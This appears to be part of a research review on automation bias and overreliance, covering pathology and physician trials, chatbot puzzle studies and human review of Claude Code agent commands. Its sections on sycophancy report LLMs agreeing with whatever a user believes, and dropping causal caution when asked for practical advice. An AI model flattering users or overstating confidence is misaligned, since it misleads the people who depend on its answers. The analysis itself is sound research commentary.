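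### Right answers that pathologists gave up

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted only cases in which wrong advice overturned a right judgement. Twenty-eight pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system's estimates on the screen. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half the images with a ten-second countdown.

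The researchers treated an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true share of tumour cells, because one method of DNA sequencing requires at least 25%. They recorded automation bias when an expert had been right alone but was wrong when aided by an incorrect AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 aided readings, or about 7%.

This rate looks low because the denominator is all 560 readings. An expert could make this kind of error only when she had been right on her own and the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues do not report how many readings met both conditions. If 100 did, the 38 errors would be a switching rate of 38%. Similarly, if the aid in the X-ray example made its 20 errors on a set of 100 images, dividing the 5 abandoned answers by all 100 images would give a rate of only 5%.

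Rosbach and colleagues note that 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range given in an earlier review of medical studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), *Automation bias*, and suggest that the effect is therefore fairly robust. But a rate calculated from all readings depends heavily on how often the aid is wrong. If the aid is wrong in half of the readings, a rate of 7% means that people gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where it erred, and in the rest they resisted the error or had already made it. If the aid is wrong in a tenth of the readings, the same rate means that they gave up a right answer in 70% of those cases. Similar rates in different studies are therefore weak evidence of similar behaviour.

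Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without the AI. People who estimate a percentage twice rarely give exactly the same figure, so an expert who first said 23% could say 27% two weeks later. The experiment did not include a second unaided reading, which would have shown how often this happens. The two-week gap has an advantage over showing advice straight after a first answer, because the experts were less likely to remember their original estimates and defend them.

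Whether the AI helped also depends on whether the measure is average error or switches across the 25% line. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts switched sides of the line to agree with the AI, they gave up 38 right answers and corrected 29 wrong ones.

Time pressure did not change the number of overturned answers, which was 19 in each condition. Experts' estimates in these cases were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4), which the researchers interpret as more severe automation bias. With so few cases and such widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

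The researchers measured anchoring separately, as how much the AI's figure influenced the expert's estimate. In a statistical model of all 560 readings, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. This measure covers both good and bad advice, and it includes shifts that do not cross the 25% line.

Suppose the true figure is 20%, an expert first estimates 22%, and the AI's figure of 30% leads her to raise her estimate to 26%. She has moved only 4 points, but she has crossed the line, so this counts as automation bias. Now suppose the true figure and her first estimate are both 60%, and the AI's figure of 30% leads her to lower her estimate to 40%. She has moved 20 points but is still on the right side of the line, so only the anchoring measure detects the effect.

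The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. An expert who ignored the AI and estimated again would still tend to move towards its figure when her first estimate had been far off, because her second estimate and the AI's figure both reflect what is in the image. An accurate second estimate could also explain part of the difference between the AI's weight when its figure was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate (0.74) and when it was further away (0.30).

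Rosbach and colleagues call anchoring a facet of automation bias, but giving weight to advice can be sensible. Neither of their measures captures the shortcut in the original definition, because the experiment did not record how carefully participants examined the images.

### Why do some studies find no automation bias?

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared experiments on AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine found automation bias and four did not. The count of nine is uncertain because their list includes one study twice and their breakdown of the positive results covers ten.

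They attribute the split to differences in participants and tasks. In five of the ten positive studies, paid online workers did tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In another two, people with relevant expertise did a task unlike their normal work. The other three gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. All four negative studies also gave experts a realistic task.

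Every study that lacked experts, a realistic task or both found automation bias, compared with three of the seven that had both. If participants and tasks made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about one time in 29. That supports Ziadeh and Knoche's explanation, but the studies differ in many other ways. Most of those that found automation bias also involved predicting the future, where people may have little evidence to check the advice against.

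The survey does not compare how the studies measured automation bias, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the split comes from definitions. Ziadeh and Knoche themselves describe automation bias as always trusting AI recommendations over one's own judgement, which is stricter than any of the measures in the X-ray example. According to Romeo and Conti, one of the positive studies, by Buçinca and colleagues, measured agreement with wrong advice.

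The effect of a definition may also depend on who the participants are. People who know little about a task make more mistakes without an aid, so they agree with wrong advice more often even if the aid doesn't influence them. An experiment with online workers could therefore report more automation bias than one with experts because the workers were less motivated, knew less, or would have made some of the counted mistakes anyway.

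The definition matters more clearly in three other studies, which Romeo and Conti describe as finding no automation bias. People in these studies were more likely to accept recommendations that fitted what they already believed. In one, on whether to renew teachers' contracts, participants were more inclined to follow low scores when the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than when it sounded Dutch. The researchers therefore attributed the errors to selective use of advice, or confirmation bias.

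Someone who accepts wrong advice because it matches her own wrong opinion shows automation bias by the agreement measure but not by the switching measure. In the X-ray example, her error would be among the 8 original ones, not the 5 new ones. These studies are good evidence that people don't defer to every recommendation, but they don't rule out automation bias in the sense of failing to check, because people may check advice less carefully when they like what it recommends.

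### What should a study report?

Lyell and Coiera found large discrepancies in how researchers reported automation bias, and few studies that tested it statistically against a control condition. A study can avoid these problems without settling on one definition if it reports each person's answers with and without the aid, case by case. Readers can then calculate agreement, switching and how far errors with the aid exceed errors without it. The study should also report whether people who were wrong without the aid made the same mistake as the aid or a different one.

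These figures should cover correct advice as well as wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, for example, reports the errors people made when alerts were missing or wrong, and also a large fall in prescribing errors when alerts were correct. A hospital needs both results to weigh the aid's benefits against its harms.

If a study has the same people answer twice, some of them, or a separate group, should answer both times without the aid to show how much people's answers vary on their own. To apply a process definition, readers also need a record of what people checked, and to judge overreliance they need to know whether checking was worthwhile.

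Details of the participants and the task matter too. Ziadeh and Knoche found only one study that reported the complexity of its task and one that reported how clear-cut its cases were, which makes it hard to explain why results differ. Researchers can calculate some missing figures later. For example, Rosbach and colleagues published their participants' data, so others can work out how often the experts' initial answers were right. But researchers can't recover how carefully the experts examined an image if the experiment did not record it.

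## Do the concepts fit generative AI?

Researchers developed all three terms for machines with narrow jobs, such as autopilots, alarms and diagnostic aids. Generative AI produces text, code or images on request, and one person may use the same large language model to look up a drug dose, draft an essay and fix a program. How well the terms fit depends on the task.

### What the older terms assume

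Skitka's flight simulation had a fixed set of events, an aid with a steady error rate, gauges participants could check it against, and responses that were clearly right or wrong. Most experiments on complacency and automation bias share these features, but many uses of generative AI lack at least one of them.

| Use | Is the task bounded? | Can the user learn how reliable it is? | Is there independent evidence? | Is the output right or wrong? |
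|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | Yes | Only for similar questions | Usually, if she looks for it | Usually |
| Drafted essay | Loosely | Hardly, since nobody scores it | For its facts, not its argument | Only its facts |
| Generated code | Yes, if she specified it well | Partly | Yes, from tests and from reading it | Partly, since working code can be insecure |
| Agent working for hours | Often not | Slowly, from a few long and varied jobs | Yes, but checking it all may take hours | Partly, since a good result can involve a harmful step |

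A pilot who has used an engine monitor for a year has seen how well it does its only job. A chatbot's accuracy on recipes is little evidence of its accuracy on drug doses, but it writes about both in the same assured tone. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) lists this consistent tone and fluent explanation as the two features that distinguish LLM advice from older automated advice.

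A fluent explanation can also make users think they have seen independent evidence when they haven't. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that an LLM had invented. The citations appeared to support the argument, but checking them meant looking for the cases elsewhere. The Royal Majesty's chart and radar map weren't independent evidence either, since both depended on the GPS.

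### Diagnosis by chatbot

The concept of automation bias needs little adjustment to fit a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis. She is using the chatbot as an ordinary decision aid. She can examine the test results herself, and the diagnosis will usually turn out to be right or wrong.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this use in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according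 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group scored about 62% on the three with errors.

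The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it compares correct advice with incorrect advice. If physicians alone would also have scored about 62% on those three cases, the chatbot's errors did no harm and the gap shows only how much correct advice helps. The researchers plausibly attribute the gap to automation bias, but the scores cannot distinguish physicians who skipped their checks from those who checked and still preferred the chatbot's answer.

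The same group's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its answer to each case, which the researchers derived from three LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

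The ratings gave physicians an estimate of how reliable the recommendation was in each case, which chatbots usually don't provide. Some physicians may have re-examined the case when they saw a red light. Others may have dropped the recommendation because of the light alone, which would replace one shortcut with another.

### Puzzles and film trivia

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people solving puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Anyone can check the answer by adding up the prices, so participants did not need outside evidence.

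Some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give a short explanation with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. In the first experiment, 121 people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it was wrong they adopted its answer about 80% of the time.

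The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% shows that wrong answers from the chatbot led people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answer by themselves.

Relying on the chatbot was not obviously unreasonable either. It was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone, and people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall. They did not know its error rate, but using it did not lower their overall accuracy.

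In the third experiment, some participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot and repeatedly saw that it made mistakes. They still followed most of its wrong answers, though they rejected more of them than participants without bonuses or feedback did (42.3% compared with 20.0%). This behavior is harder to defend and looks more like a decision shortcut than sensible delegation, especially as the puzzles were easy to check.

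In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI affects people's decision to answer a question at all. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose a model that almost always got these questions wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, some participants won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

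| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request. With no money at stake, participants refused to answer 1% of the time with this advice, compared with 35% without AI.

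Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that when they answered. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading chatbots, all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to such chatbots had some reason to expect a good answer.

The payments made it worth answering whenever a person was more than 50% sure. If participants meant their confidence ratings as percentages, those with AI were right to answer given what they believed, but they were wrong to believe it. This is evidence of overtrust more than of reduced checking, because participants had little except their own memories to check the advice against. The experiments also measured whether people declined to answer, which older studies seldom did, since a pilot with a failing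 engine can't decline to respond.

All of these experiments exposed participants to errors far more often than most users encounter them. A physician whose chatbot is wrong once a month has more reason to rely on it, but less practice at noticing its mistakes, than one whose chatbot is wrong in half of her cases.

### Supervising an agent

An AI agent carries out a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands, to reach a goal. Supervising one resembles watching an autopilot, so complacency is the natural term for monitoring an agent too little. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to agents, cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that industrial automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst.

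The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For most of its history it asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file, but users could turn on automatic approval. Blockchain News reports from Anthropic's data that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

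Approving each action less often clearly reduces one kind of checking. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users had switched to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes. A simpler possible explanation is that users who have turned off permission requests can no longer refuse them, so they have to interrupt the agent to stop anything.

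Anthropic interprets these figures as a steady accumulation of trust, but it also acknowledges that some users may have been changing the default setting to suit their preferences, according to its report as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Either way, the data cannot establish complacency without a standard for how many of the agent's actions needed a human check.

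In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval based on a safety classifier the default for many users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reviewing permission requests manually approve 97% of them, and cites this as a sign that approval can become a habit. The approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

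A test with known dangerous commands is more informative, because the testers should have stopped every one. According to Hyrax, a blog that summarised Anthropic's results, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes careless approval to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention. This could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, as could complacency or a vigilance decrement. But approval fatigue does not explain why testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. They may not have been reading the requests even then, or they may have read them without recognising the danger, which would not be complacency.

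Hyrax also notes that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve requests by reflex. That may be true, but users also have more reasons to reject a plan than a request, because a safe plan may still not be what they want.

Some users don't watch the agent at all while it works. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a user describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three proposed code changes when it stopped at 5 a.m. Leaving it unattended was complacent only if some standard required him to monitor it overnight. If his team allows unattended work, the important check is his review in the morning. The proposed changes are recommendations, and if he accepts them without reading the code, automation bias describes the problem better than complacency.

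### Writing with no right answer

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to draft an essay on whether cities should ban cars, then edits the draft and submits it. If she had no opinion beforehand, she didn't give one up for the chatbot's. A good essay could argue either side, so a researcher can't count her conclusion as an error. Automation bias covers her accepting false statistics without checking them, but not the possibility that she got her position from the draft.

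*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how people move from writing text to judging what an AI has written, and become more likely to settle for anything plausible. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which writers using an LLM produced less varied ideas and converged on similar phrasing, even after they stopped using it. This can happen even if no essay contains a mistake, and the loss appears only when someone compares the essays.

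Overreliance can apply to the student's essay if someone sets a standard for how much reliance is appropriate. A teacher who wants to assess the student's own reasoning can reasonably object if she took it from an AI draft, but an employer who wants a clear leaflet by noon may not mind where the reasoning came from. To study whether a draft shapes writers' opinions, an experimenter could ask some of them for their position before they see it, then ask all of them a week later whether they still agree with what they submitted.

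### Fluent reasons

Older aids mostly gave an alert or a label, whereas a chatbot can justify any answer in good prose. The scoping review reports that instant, fluent answers weaken the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. But reasons can also make checking easier, because a reader may notice a bad step in an argument even if she could not have questioned the answer alone.

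Shaw and Nave's experiments cannot show which effect is larger, because every answer came with an explanation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also did not test whether human-like cues made people accept the answers. Krügel and colleagues found that adding an argument did not make ChatGPT's advice more influential, but Jones and colleagues found that conversation made an LLM more persuasive. Conversation may therefore influence people more than explanations do.

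### Following oneself

LLMs also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a manager is choosing between two explanations for falling sales, and her hunches are right 70% of the time. If an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises to about 90%:

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

If a chatbot would have agreed with either explanation, the chance stays at 70%, though the answer on her screen may be the same in both cases.

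A manager who acts on the chatbot's agreement would have chosen the same explanation without it, so an experiment comparing her decisions with and without the aid would show no effect. The weight of advice also can't be calculated when the advice matches her first estimate. But if she cancels a customer survey because the chatbot confirmed her hunch, she has let its output replace other information, which is automation bias by the 1996 definition even though the original mistake was hers.

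Okumura found that what a user asks for can affect how much doubt an answer contains. He gave four LLMs six business scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models withheld a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of responses when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice. One follow-up message asking them to reconsider the causal relationships restored their caution in 71% to 100% of cases.

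The experiment tested models, not their users, so it does not show that anyone would have followed the advice. It does suggest that a manager who asks how to act on some figures will get a more confident answer than one who asks what the figures prove. If the first manager then relies too heavily on the answer, her question is part of the cause. Older accounts did not need to cover this, because an engine warning did not depend on how a pilot worded a question.

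### Offloading, delegation and surrender

Some researchers have proposed new terms. Cognitive offloading, which Risko and Gilbert described in 2016, is the oldest and least controversial. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) explains it as handing a narrow task to a tool while keeping control of the wider problem, as when someone uses a calculator for the arithmetic in a tax return. The term is a neutral name for delegation that may be sensible. Researchers can measure it by recording which parts of a task people hand over, whether or not the tool makes a mistake.

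Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, use cognitive delegation for progressive outsourcing of reasoning that leaves people less able to work alone. They propose testing people periodically without AI and calculating:

Drift rate = (Q₂ − Q₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are a person's unaided scores at times t₁ and t₂. If she scores 75 in January and 69 in July, her drift rate is −1 point a month. Drift rate is separate from the older terms, because she could lose or keep her skill regardless of how often she checks outputs.

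Di Santi and Florida's measure of dependence works less well. They divide the AI's score by the joint score of person and AI, and treat results between 0.8 and 1 as a sign that the AI dominates. In the earlier worked example, the aid alone got 90 answers right, and a person who checked its outputs well got 95. The ratio is 0.95, so she would count as dominated by the AI. Even if she corrected every error, the ratio would be 0.9, still within that range. Di Santi and Florida have tested their measures only in a computer simulation, without human data.

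Cognitive surrender is Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person keeps reasoning and uses the tool to help. They also call it broader than automation bias, which they describe in terms of specific errors of omission and commission. That description is fair for studies that define automation bias by errors, but the shortcut Mosier and Skitka originally meant by the term is very close to cognitive surrender.

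The experiments do not separate the concepts either. In trials where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender (73.2% of these trials) and rejecting it in favour of the right answer as offloading (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, people rejected its answer but were still wrong. Following wrong advice is already the most common measure of automation bias, and it does not show how much thought people gave to the answer. The measure of offloading is odd too, because someone who ignores the chatbot and solves the puzzle herself has not offloaded anything.

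Other researchers already use "surrender" differently. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* applies it to students who spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge. That outcome is closer to what Di Santi and Florida mean by "delegation". In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) dispute the theory behind the term. Shaw and Nave treat AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, while Ganapini and colleagues call it "System 0", which comes before both.

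Surrender could still become a distinct concept. Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own, which automation bias does not require. Their three experiments did not test this directly. They measured answers, chatbot use and confidence, but a person can be confident in an answer she knows came from a chatbot. Researchers could test the idea by later asking participants which answers they had worked out themselves, and whether they could defend them without the chatbot.

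### Old terms or new ones?

The case for keeping the old terms is strongest when the task has not changed much. A doctor considering a chatbot's diagnosis and a programmer monitoring an AI agent face problems that researchers have studied for decades, using methods that can distinguish errors caused by skipped checks from errors with other causes. A new name for the same behaviour would make those studies harder to find and compare. It might also make ordinary mistakes sound like a loss of free will, as "surrender" does.

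New terms are useful when they cover something the old ones leave out. Generative AI may harm a writer who takes her opinion from an AI draft, a student who can no longer solve problems alone or a manager whose chatbot agrees with everything, even if nobody can identify a failure they missed or a wrong recommendation they followed. Researchers can already measure cognitive offloading and skill loss without relying on errors, but they do not yet have such a measure for cognitive surrender. For now, surrender is better treated as a hypothesis about automation bias than as a replacement for it.

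The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced overreliance, although they liked this arrangement less. A hospital could adopt the same rule for chatbot diagnoses. The rule would help less with an agent working overnight. A student with no opinion about cars would have to form one before seeing the AI's recommendation.
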